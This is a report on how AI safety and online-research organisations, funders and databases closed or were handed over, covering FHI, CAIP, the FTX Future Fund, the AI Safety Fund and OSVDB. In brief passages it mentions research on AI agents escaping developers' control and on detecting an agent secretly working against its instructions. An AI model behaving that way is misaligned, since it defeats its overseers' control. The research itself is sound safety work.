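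It's unclear how much of the partnership's work these groups replaced, since nobody seems to have compared the coverage. Conditions for this kind of research have also got harder. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), from a similar centre at Indiana University, mentions worse access to platform data, scarce funding and researchers being targeted for their work, although the centre is thriving with support from the Knight Foundation.

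### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

A lawsuit can end a smaller body much faster. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of a trade association called the World Federation of Advertisers, helped companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. On 6 August 2024 Elon Musk's company X sued the federation and several large advertisers, alleging that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott. Two days later the federation told its members it was discontinuing GARM, and said the allegations had drained GARM's resources and finances. No court had ruled on X's claims, and GARM's members had almost no time to arrange a successor.

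GARM's closure comes close to showing that legal costs alone can end a small organisation. But a House committee had published a hostile report on GARM the month before, and GARM's member companies may have worried more about their own liability than about its budget.

Lawsuits don't always have this effect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X also sued, won a dismissal and may have gained from the publicity. But the watchdog group Media Matters laid off about a dozen people in May 2024 because of suits from Musk and Republican attorneys general. Jackson points out that someone as rich as Musk doesn't need to win, because legal fees alone can ruin most research groups. Foundations have responded with a fund that offers disinformation researchers free legal advice, and representation for the few who are sued. The fund would have helped with one of GARM's problems, but it wouldn't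 reassure a university that dislikes the publicity.

### The 2026 campaign against AI evaluators

In September 2026, critics attacking AI evaluators used some of the same language. They were responding to a proposal to place more embedded assessors in the leading AI companies. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had published an open letter on the conditions such assessors need.

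David Sacks, a top Trump adviser on AI according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, linked to the letter in a post on X. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) argued that social media companies had hired safety teams that worked with left-wing groups to silence conservatives. He wrote that the new plan was to place "unfireable EA minders" in every AI company, where their control would be wider and harder to see. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety.

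Three days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group, made a longer version of the argument in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which compares AI safety to the early "censorship industry" and names METR, the nonprofit evaluator, as part of it. Its main example of someone who moved from one field to the other is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts without banning him, and later advised an OpenAI grant programme on public participation in AI rules.

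The Foundation documents Ovadya's career reasonably well, but advising a grant programme is different from evaluating models, and one person's career is thin evidence about a whole field. The complaints about METR in the article's summary are about its chief executive's views on immigration and its collaboration with RAND, a research organisation with large government contracts. Neither has much to do with censorship. METR's published work is about whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, and no one in the campaign has pointed to a case of an evaluator making a company suppress a political opinion.

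Sacks's claim that the assessors would be unfireable is a prediction about the proposal, not a description of OpenAI's current pilots, which end after a few weeks or months. His worry about accountability is more serious. If a law required embedded assessors, someone would have to decide who chooses them, who can remove them, and whether they may also assess the opinions a chatbot expresses. Evaluators who want the public's trust should have good answers to these questions, whatever they think of Sacks.

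The best-supported criticism concerns personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Bass (2026), in a post calling for a congressional investigation, goes much further and claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from AI companies, and the link Bass describes is indirect, through a foundation that holds Anthropic shares.

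A person can take the ties seriously without believing any of the claims about censorship. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks whether the public would trust people evaluating an oil company if they had similar ties to its investors and former staff. This seems a fair test, and it applies even if everyone involved is honest.

The campaign has some political support. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe a memo circulating in the White House in which a Trump political adviser attacks effective altruism and links it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But so far the campaign seems to consist of posts, articles and that memo, and no congressional inquiry into METR appears to have followed. METR would find an inquiry harder to withstand than SIO did, because Stanford could pay millions in legal fees and METR has no university to cover such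 costs. Grants restricted to research would not normally pay for lawyers either.

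## The Future of Humanity Institute and three small AI safety nonprofits

The Stanford Internet Observatory shrank as its founding grants ran out, but the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford closed in April 2024 with much of its biggest grant unspent. Three small AI safety nonprofits had the more common problem of too little money. AI Safety Support paused indefinitely in 2023, and Arkose and the Center for AI Policy stopped most or all of their work in 2025.

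FHI did academic research, AI Safety Support helped newcomers to the field, Arkose recruited experienced researchers, and the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress. None of the four evaluated models or had access to unreleased ones, so their closures can't show what happens to a half-finished evaluation. But evaluators hire similar people and depend on similar grants, and they could lose their staff, hosts or funders in the same ways.

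### Oxford's freeze on hiring and fundraising

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, with three years of funding, to study large questions such as how humanity might go extinct. It was one of the first academic groups to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and donors became much more interested after Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave FHI £13.3 million. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

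FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which handled its hiring and grants. According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the faculty had too few administrators to hire people as fast as the grant allowed, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

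FHI hired most researchers for two or three years at a time, so under the freeze it shrank as people left. By June 2022 it had only as many staff as in 2017, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history based on interviews with many of those involved. Some work stopped much earlier. During the first wave of Covid, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project, and a donor offered to pay to extend it worldwide. The university's rules made the money too hard to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers, so the extension never happened.

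In January 2023 an offensive email about race that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. It cleared him in August, but late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that he learned of the closure only in March 2024, months after that decision, from a university IT worker who wanted Hammond's computer back. The public found out on 16 April, the day FHI closed.

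In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has said publicly only that it regularly reviews how it organises research.

Ough also found people who thought FHI had brought much of this on itself. Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg, who worked at FHI for 18 years and is sharply critical of the faculty's bureaucracy, admits that the institute invested too little in that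 relationship. The Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests and was in the same faculty, was still open when Ough's history appeared in November 2024. It may have got on better because it was more conventional. The faculty's rules were probably a bad fit for FHI, and FHI seems to have made few allies who might have relaxed them.

Judging by its bank balance, FHI could have kept running for years. Whoever controls the contracts of a university-based evaluator could likewise close it while it still has plenty of money. Moving is also difficult. FHI's senior staff discussed joining an Oxford college, transferring to the physics faculty and leaving the university, but they valued the Oxford name and none of the plans worked out. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

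### What FHI left behind

Sandberg's final report entered Oxford's research archive on 12 April 2024, four days before the closure, according to the archive's record for the Future of Humanity Institute (2024). It runs to about 90 pages and covers FHI's history, its research on each subject, and its mistakes. The closing website links to the report, to a collection of technical papers and to old copies of the institute's site, so FHI's published work is about as safe as a closed organisation's can be.

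The report's advice is useful for other organisations too. Sandberg thinks that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum, and that FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. However, one member quoted in the report doubts that anyone could recreate FHI from a description of how it worked, because it depended on unusual people and a particular intellectual culture rather than on its structure.

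The researchers mostly kept working on the same subjects in different places. Toby Ord, for example, moved to AI governance research elsewhere in Oxford, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety company. Nobody rebuilt the institute that had brought them together. Sandberg was sad about this but saw an advantage in FHI closing before it outlived its purpose, since old institutions can keep using money that newer ones need. By 2024 AI companies, governments and other research centres were working on questions that FHI had once studied almost alone.

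### The Centre for the Governance of AI

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had left three years earlier, in 2021, to become an independent nonprofit. GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions, but GovAI gave a different reason at the time. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had been offered a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his Oxford post. GovAI also mentioned in its announcement that a nonprofit would have much less administration, so Sandberg's explanation is probably partly right.

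The separation took several months. Garfinkel, who became acting director, reported that GovAI raised $3.8 million, set up new management and a new website, and arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, to act as its fiscal sponsor. At its relaunch GovAI had a team of ten, including Dafoe as president, and kept its research, its seminars and its fellowship for people new to the field. It was also advertising jobs, while FHI could hire only by negotiating exceptions to the freeze.

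Independence brought GovAI a new problem with conflicts of interest. It had first planned for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader while working at DeepMind, and a reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could then study the regulation of AI companies fairly. By the relaunch, Garfinkel led GovAI and Dafoe advised it. GovAI also published a conflict of interest policy and said that it did not accept money from private companies. An evaluator would need to be even stricter, since few people would trust test results from a group whose president worked for the company being tested.

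GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and 74 people took part in its fellowships, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some of its research that year dealt with how outside reviewers could check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks.

If GovAI had stayed, the freeze would probably have shrunk it, and in 2024 the faculty would have closed whatever was left. Its researchers were in demand and would have found other jobs, perhaps together. But by leaving early they kept a working team, a name and a set of funders, which they would otherwise have had to rebuild. GovAI was also somewhat lucky, since one person's job offer determined when it moved, and it had money and a friendly charity nearby to handle the paperwork.

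### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, helped people trying to enter the field. It ran a newsletter, gave career advice, offered free health coaching and acted as fiscal sponsor for other projects. Supporters thought it especially valuable for people who didn't know anyone in AI safety. Its community services had already been on hold for some time when its head announced an indefinite pause, so users got no formal notice.

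The head gave two reasons for the pause, burnout and lack of money. The charity had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety and related work, and ran out of money while waiting for an answer. A few days after announcing the pause, the head learned that the fund had not decided because it was short of money too. A private donor who could have funded the charity for a whole year had also held back, assuming that the fund had plenty of money and that its delay meant it had some worry about the charity. In fact, the fund would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the usual standard.

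By then, new money would not have helped, because the head no longer wanted to run the service and turned down offers of funding in advance. A late grant can't bring back a leader who has had enough, even if it pays the organisation's debts. Very small evaluators may be just as dependent on one person.

The legal entity survived and continued to sponsor its other projects. The head started Ashgro, which offers fiscal sponsorship, and AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group, took on several advice services. A Slack discussion group could also continue, but it needed someone new to look after it. It is less clear who, if anyone, took over the health coaching. Fiscal sponsorship, the service whose sudden end could have done the most damage, most clearly continued.

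### Arkose

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in AI safety research. Its staff emailed researchers who had published papers at the main machine-learning conferences, offered them a one-to-one call, and pointed them to work that might suit them. Arkose held calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. In its closing post, it reported that 78% of them said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety.

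The 78% figure is a share of the 52% of participants who gave feedback, which comes to about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. They answered immediately afterwards, when they could report an intention but had hardly had time to act on it. There was no comparison group, and someone who accepts a call about AI safety may well have been moving towards the field anyway. The calls may have been very useful, but the survey isn't enough to establish that. A reader of the post asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications, which would be much better evidence.

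Arkose closed because it had run out of funders to ask. Over the previous year, it had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones. It got little or no feedback, but guessed that funders might worry that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. With little money left, it decided to close rather than redesign its work around what funders might want.

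The post offered advice for anyone trying something similar, but named no successor. One reader thought that no other organisation filled Arkose's niche, and nobody seems to have taken it over since. GovAI's fellowships also bring people into the field, but they provide training in governance, whereas Arkose looked for established technical researchers, whom evaluators also need.

### The Center for AI Policy

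Of the four organisations, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was the most closely connected to oversight. It wrote a model bill that would have required independent private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that voluntary evaluators have little bargaining power because a company that dislikes their terms can do without them. CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, and offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, none of which passed.

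In 2024 CAIP raised money easily. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom, and Green-Lowe estimated that raising a new employee's salary took about one hour of work, while finding the employee took 80. CAIP grew to ten people, but its income fell by more than half in 2025. In May, Green-Lowe published an appeal saying CAIP would close without new money within 30 days. It was spending $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left, some of which it needed to pay staff for unused holiday and to wind up properly.

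Green-Lowe thought CAIP couldn't easily shrink. Its two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress, and they relied on colleagues who understood the technology, wrote policy and organised supporters. An evaluator whose tests need three kinds of specialist has a similar problem, because cutting one kind may stop the work while saving only a third of the salaries.

The late appeal made fundraising harder too. A $5,000 donation achieves very little if the organisation closes the next month, so each donor has a reason to wait for others to give first. CAIP listed one project on Manifund, a website that collects donations only if a project reaches its minimum target, which reduces that risk.

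In June 2025 the Center for AI Policy laid off most of its staff. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart, or $900,000 in all. It kept its legal status, and in August 2026 its website still offered free confidential advice on draft bills and a network for young campaigners. The site also hosts its research, recordings and model bill. Staff compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

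When CAIP closed, several other groups were also lobbying Congress on AI safety, but a former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comprehensive federal bill like CAIP's. The bill's text is still available, but CAIP had rewritten it after only a year to suit a more Republican Congress, so it will probably need revising again.

### Why funders said no

Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. None gave a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said they had more promising options, some had lost faith in politics as a way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP was not a good use of money.

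The first answer may be a good reason. Grantmakers have limited money, so keeping a mediocre organisation open means refusing a better one. People familiar with the funding told the former employee that CAIP's mistakes, particularly hiring too fast and putting people in unsuitable jobs, mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. Advocacy also carries risks that research mostly doesn't, because a careless lobbyist can make an issue partisan. A funder could reasonably think AI safety needs lobbyists and still decline to fund CAIP's.

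A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that funders had another motive. Many large funders invest in AI companies or have close ties to people who do, which might make them reluctant to support groups that want to slow AI development. The reader was not confident of this, and pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP. Such a motive would matter more for an evaluator, because its donors might own shares in a company whose models it had just found dangerous.

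Funders rarely publish their reasons, so outsiders can't check whether a group closed because it was weak or because it was unlucky. CAIP's eight refusals may be weaker evidence against it than they seem, because some of those funders were relying on what others had told them. If funders copy each other, eight refusals may reflect only two or three real assessments. AI Safety Support's private donor also reacted to another funder, taking a delay at one fund as a bad sign.

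Funders have reasons to keep quiet. Public criticism could damage an organisation that might otherwise find money elsewhere, and explaining every rejection carefully would take a lot of time. Funders could still tell applicants more in private. The Long-Term Future Fund could have told AI Safety Support that the fund was short of money without assessing the charity at all, and the charity could have passed that on to the donor who was waiting.

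## When the funder or fund manager closes

AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for an answer from the Long-Term Future Fund, which announced its own closure in 2026. Two other funds for AI safety research had already lost their managers, the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 and the AI Safety Fund in 2025. A funder's closure can do more damage than a rejection, because all its grantees start looking for new money at the same time, mostly from the same few donors. But it can do very little damage if someone else takes over the money and keeps making grants.

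### Promised grants from FTX

The FTX Future Fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year on projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to a Reuters report summarised by ABI, an American association of bankruptcy professionals. The fund also let outside agents make grants on its behalf with little supervision. These agents funded many independent AI safety researchers, as a grantee recalls in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*.

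The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Their open letter warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Grantees therefore had no useful notice. The fund had never disclosed an endowment, and most of its money came from Bankman-Fried, so its ability to pay grants depended on his finances. A researcher who had left a job because of a promised grant, or a charity that had hired someone, had little hope of receiving the money.

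### How a bankruptcy estate reclaims grants

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, its new managers collect what it still owns, known as the estate, to pay its creditors. American law also lets them sue to recover some payments the company made before it failed, which lawyers call a clawback. They can generally go back two years if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. The Future Fund was less than a year old, so all its grants fell within the two years. A charity may owe the money even if it had no part in the fraud and has already spent every dollar on the work the donor wanted.

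Congress partly protected charities from clawbacks in 1998, but the law covers donations by individuals, not companies, and doesn't apply where the donor intended to defraud creditors. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation the FTX estate sued, thinks Congress should have included companies and foundations, and says several judges have called for reform after reluctantly ruling against charities. A reader replied that strong protection would encourage the owners of a failing company to give away money they owed to others, and that a charity at least gets some use from a donation, whereas the victims of the fraud get nothing from it. This is a good argument against a complete exemption, but it doesn't address the problem of a small charity that couldn't practically check whether a famous donor was solvent.

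In practice the estate concentrated on large grants. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by Molly from Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes an examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in 2024. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations from all parts of FTX. They started with the largest and had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. They decided the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in.

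But small grantees could not rely on this. Molly knew of many with less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment, and she did not know the lawyers' cutoff. The deadline for new American claims passed only in November 2024, as Molly explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A reader in New Zealand thought grantees there might have to wait six years. Until the deadline, a cautious board could not spend FTX money, so having it in the bank made a charity's runway look longer than it was.

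### What AI safety organisations paid back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where METR began, had a fairly easy decision. It still had most of the $1.25 million it had received from the FTX Foundation in 2022, and other donors were happy to replace the money. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It set aside the full amount, and by 2024 it had returned the grant, less its legal and administrative costs. ARC acknowledged that the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants.

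Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, operates LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers publish and discuss AI safety work. When FTX collapsed, Lightcone had already spent nearly all of about $4 million in FTX funding. It asked its two largest remaining funders for money to return to the FTX estate. Open Philanthropy refused, and the other gave barely enough to pay Lightcone's existing bills. Habryka says Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of its assets and cash, and that the estate rejected the offer and sued. He had also ignored some of the estate's earlier messages because every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait. He now thinks that was probably a mistake.

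In the settlement, Lightcone returned around half of its FTX money, and it spent another 15% of the original amount on legal fees, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, and a related organisation provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of any future grants that his advisers recommended for Lightcone, until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. The FTX grant therefore reduced Lightcone's income from a different donor well after FTX had collapsed. Defending the case also took most of Habryka's energy for a year, which is a serious loss for a small organisation even if it wins.

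Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, paid the FTX estate $26,786,503 in a settlement, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. The charities were the legal home of several projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* said that new donations would not go towards the settlement, and that the projects would become separate legal entities over the following year or two, partly because the FTX affair had made the downsides of centralisation more obvious. When projects share a legal sponsor, a grant to one from a donor like FTX can put the others at risk, even if they never dealt with that donor.

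An intermediary can also protect the organisations it funds. GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health charities, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another fund and passed it on to its top charities. In May 2024 it agreed to return $625,000, which it paid from its unrestricted funds so that those charities would not face claims. Effective Ventures had also passed on some FTX money. According to a reader's comment under *Habryka's Quick takes*, court papers for Effective Ventures' American settlement stated that suing many of the smaller recipients would have been uneconomical.

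The estate dealt with at least two other AI safety organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. In October 2023 the estate asked a court to help it get information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. It is unclear whether the center, which later helped create the MASK honesty test, repaid anything.

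By 2024 the moral case for returning grants had become more complicated. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that most customers could expect about 118% of the value of their claims, and that hedge funds that had bought claims cheaply stood to make the largest profits. The estate had raised more than $880 million by selling FTX's shares in Anthropic. ARC had said that it might reconsider if customers recovered everything, but it returned its grant anyway. Returning it still seems reasonable, because the estate valued claims at cryptocurrency prices from the day of the bankruptcy. As Fortune (2025) noted, the market later rebounded, so customers could receive more than 100% of their claims and still have less than if they had kept their coins.

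### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pays for outside research on advanced AI models, including independent tests of dangerous abilities. It opened in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and philanthropies and private donors including Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. The companies did not choose the grantees. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that organises collaborations between companies, governments and charities, administered the fund. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives.

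The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, emphasised this separation by calling Meridian the fund's "independent administrator" in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Under Meridian, the fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. One result was the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. The test has 322 questions, some with photographs and microscope images, about solving practical problems in virus experiments.

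The fund invited proposals for a second round in late 2024. In June 2025, before any awards, Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Forum began managing the fund directly. The Forum gave no reason for Meridian's closure in its accounts of the change. In November 2025 the Forum awarded a little over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

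Several grantees test AI models as their main work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Apollo Research for software to detect an AI agent secretly working against its instructions. SecureBio's grant is for evaluating whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Other grants went to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, for work on the gap between a model's safety in ordinary use and under attack, and to the University of Illinois for tests of agents that could be used in cyberattacks.

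The handover preserved much of the fund's work. The 11 recipients got their money, and the grants still covered the subjects in the original calls. The Forum could continue supporting groups that had already done useful work for the fund, such as SecureBio. If it had returned the money to the donors and told more than 100 applicants to start again, some of these projects would probably never have happened.

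The awards came about a year after the calls for proposals. It is hard to say how much of the delay the change of manager caused, since around half the year had passed before Meridian's announcement. AI agents improved so much during that year that a proposal from late 2024 to test them would have needed substantial revision by the time the money arrived.

The greater harm was probably to the fund's independence. The Forum's annual report lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AI companies had supplied much of the money from the start, so evaluators who took it already had a conflict of interest, but Meridian was at least an intermediary between them and the companies. After the handover, an evaluator that wanted another grant had to ask an association whose board members all came from companies the evaluator might test.

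There is no sign that the companies used this position to protect themselves. Some of the projects could easily produce embarrassing results about the companies' models, and the Forum may have better technical judgement than Meridian did. The Forum says it chose the projects through a "rigorous review process", but it did not name the reviewers or explain what role, if any, the advisory board had. If company interests influenced the choices, the evidence would mostly be in the roughly 90 proposals the Forum rejected, which are not public.

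The issue will matter less in future because little money is left. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, and the annual report puts the whole fund at $12 million, so at most about $2.8 million remains before administrative costs. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. As the new manager, the Forum will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

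### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017, when few other funders made grants for AI safety. It collected donations, and a small group of managers decided how to spend them. Most of the managers spent the rest of their time on their own AI safety work. The fund was particularly useful to individuals and new projects, because anyone could apply at any time without an introduction. The fund was a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handled its legal and administrative work.

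The managers are closing the fund largely because they want to do other things. They also see less need for it, since several other grantmakers now fund AI safety at scale and employees of AI companies are expected to give away billions of dollars. Legal problems also contributed. Some of the grants that the fund's head found most promising went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to political advocacy, and these took up a disproportionate amount of the Centre's time and exposed it to more risk. The head thought the Centre's caution was reasonable, but gradually began avoiding applications that would be difficult for it. The Future of Humanity Institute had similar but more serious trouble with Oxford.

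Under the closure plan, the old managers will oversee up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform that Habryka started. The rest will go to the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at the Centre under Lowe Lundin, who will also advise on the larger share.

Lightcone Commons uses a method called the S-Process, which other funders have used to distribute more than $100 million. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round is expected to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn is taking part, as is Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving.

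Habryka is also one of the LTFF's managers, so he has an obvious conflict of interest. Lightcone has waived its platform and evaluator fees, which total 5%, on the LTFF's contribution. This removes the most direct financial incentive, but the money still makes Habryka's new platform larger and more attractive to other funders. The managers mainly argue that people donated to the LTFF because they trusted its managers, who would still make most of the decisions under the plan. Donors who trusted the Centre's legal caution more than the managers' taste might have preferred a different split.

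Applicants should have a fairly smooth transition. The managers have moved almost all applications, with each applicant's permission, to Lightcone Commons, a platform that can fund individuals, companies and groups outside the United States. People can also apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which is already accepting applications and plans to make small grants throughout the year. Its share of the LTFF's money lets it start making grants before it has raised much of its own. Its remit is somewhat narrower than that of the LTFF, which could in principle fund work on any serious risk to humanity's long-term future.

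The managers decided not to pass on the fund's name. They thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should not inherit a reputation it had not earned. The new fund will have to persuade donors by itself, although the LTFF's head plans to advise it.

### Comparing the three endings

| | Notice | Where the money went | Effect on grantees and applicants |
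|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | None; staff resigned a day before the bankruptcy | FTX's creditors | Unpaid promises failed, and the estate could reclaim past grants |
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian announced its closure about five months before the second-round awards | The Frontier Model Forum, then 11 grantees | Second-round awards went ahead about a year after the call |
| Long-Term Future Fund | New fund already open to applicants at the announcement | Up to three-quarters under the old managers, the rest to the new fund | Almost all applications moved, with permission |

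More notice would have helped FTX's grantees but wouldn't have saved their grants, because the Future Fund depended on money from a company that turned out to be insolvent. The other two funds lost only their managers. Their donors were still solvent, and much of the money seems to have been in the funds already, so someone else could spend it. An evaluator deciding whether to hire on the strength of a grant should therefore find out whether the fund already has the money, where it came from, and how long the managers intend to stay.

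Existing LTFF grantees also have some protection because the Centre for Effective Altruism is staying open. The fund was never a separate legal entity, so the Centre is presumably still responsible for any grants it has agreed to pay.

A grantmaker's money is much easier to transfer than its judgement. The LTFF's managers recognised this and retired the name, although keeping it would have helped the new team raise money. The AI Safety Fund kept its name when its manager changed. The Forum acknowledges the change on the fund's website, but an evaluator's list of funders may give only the fund's name. A reader who remembers the fund's original design could easily assume that an independent body chose the evaluator, when the AI companies' own association did.

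## Vulnerability databases and the AI Incident Database

An incident tracker soon loses much of its value unless somebody keeps adding to it. The closest precedents come from computer security, where people have kept public catalogues of software flaws for decades. The Open Sourced Vulnerability Database closed in 2016, and the much larger CVE programme came within hours of losing its contract in 2025. The AI Incident Database, modelled partly on those catalogues, is still running, with two editors and an uncertain income.

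### What makes a tracker useful

A CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies a software flaw, so that the researcher who found it, the company that wrote the program, the firms that sell scanning tools and a hospital's IT department all know they are discussing the same one. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is the "Log4Shell" flaw that caused a worldwide scramble in December 2021. The AI Incident Database numbers harms similarly. Its Incident 6 is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016. Articles about Tay are filed under that number, so a heavily reported incident still counts once.

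A tracker also needs definitions that stay the same. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explained the choice of the word "incident" at a US government workshop in May 2026. In his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), he rejected "accident" and "failure" because they leave out intended harms, and "vulnerability" and "hazard" because they don't describe events. If an editor later broadened the definition, the number of recorded incidents would rise even if AI had become no more harmful.

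A tracker is most useful if its series has no gaps. Someone who restarts one after two years can search old news, but some articles will have disappeared, and knowing which stories turned out to matter may affect which ones the new editor includes. A long series also lets researchers compare harm with use. McGregor gave the example of self-driving cars, which are getting safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road. Total crashes could rise despite that improvement, and nobody could tell from a count that covered only one year.

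### The Open Sourced Vulnerability Database

Volunteers began the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) in 2002 and opened it to the public in 2004. They wanted a free, thorough catalogue that no vendor controlled, and they recorded many flaws that had no CVE number. A nonprofit, the Open Security Foundation, later ran the database.

The work was tedious and never finished. Few volunteers kept it up for long, so a handful of people did most of it. The foundation let individuals use the database for free but asked companies that built it into their products to buy a licence. A company called Risk Based Security sold the licences and paid for much of the research.

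Many companies used the data without paying. In 2014 the maintainers publicly accused the security company McAfee of asking about a licence and then, instead of buying one, copying entries with an automated script that made more than 2,000 requests. A small nonprofit can do little about this except block the script, which may also block legitimate users, or sue a company with far more lawyers.

OSVDB closed without notice on 5 April 2016. In announcing the closure that day, its maintainers wrote that the industry had not wanted to support the project, that they had struggled for over ten years at great personal expense, and that they were not looking for anyone to rescue it. Users who had followed the complaints about unpaid use could still have foreseen trouble.

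The research continued in VulnDB, a subscription product from Risk Based Security, where some of OSVDB's leading figures worked. The security company Flashpoint bought Risk Based Security in 2022 and still sells VulnDB. In some ways the handover was very successful, because the data, the people and their tacit knowledge stayed together, and the work finally had a reliable income. But the public lost free access. Many CVE records had cited OSVDB entries, and those links stopped working. The records still contained the OSVDB numbers, but ordinary readers could no longer look them up.

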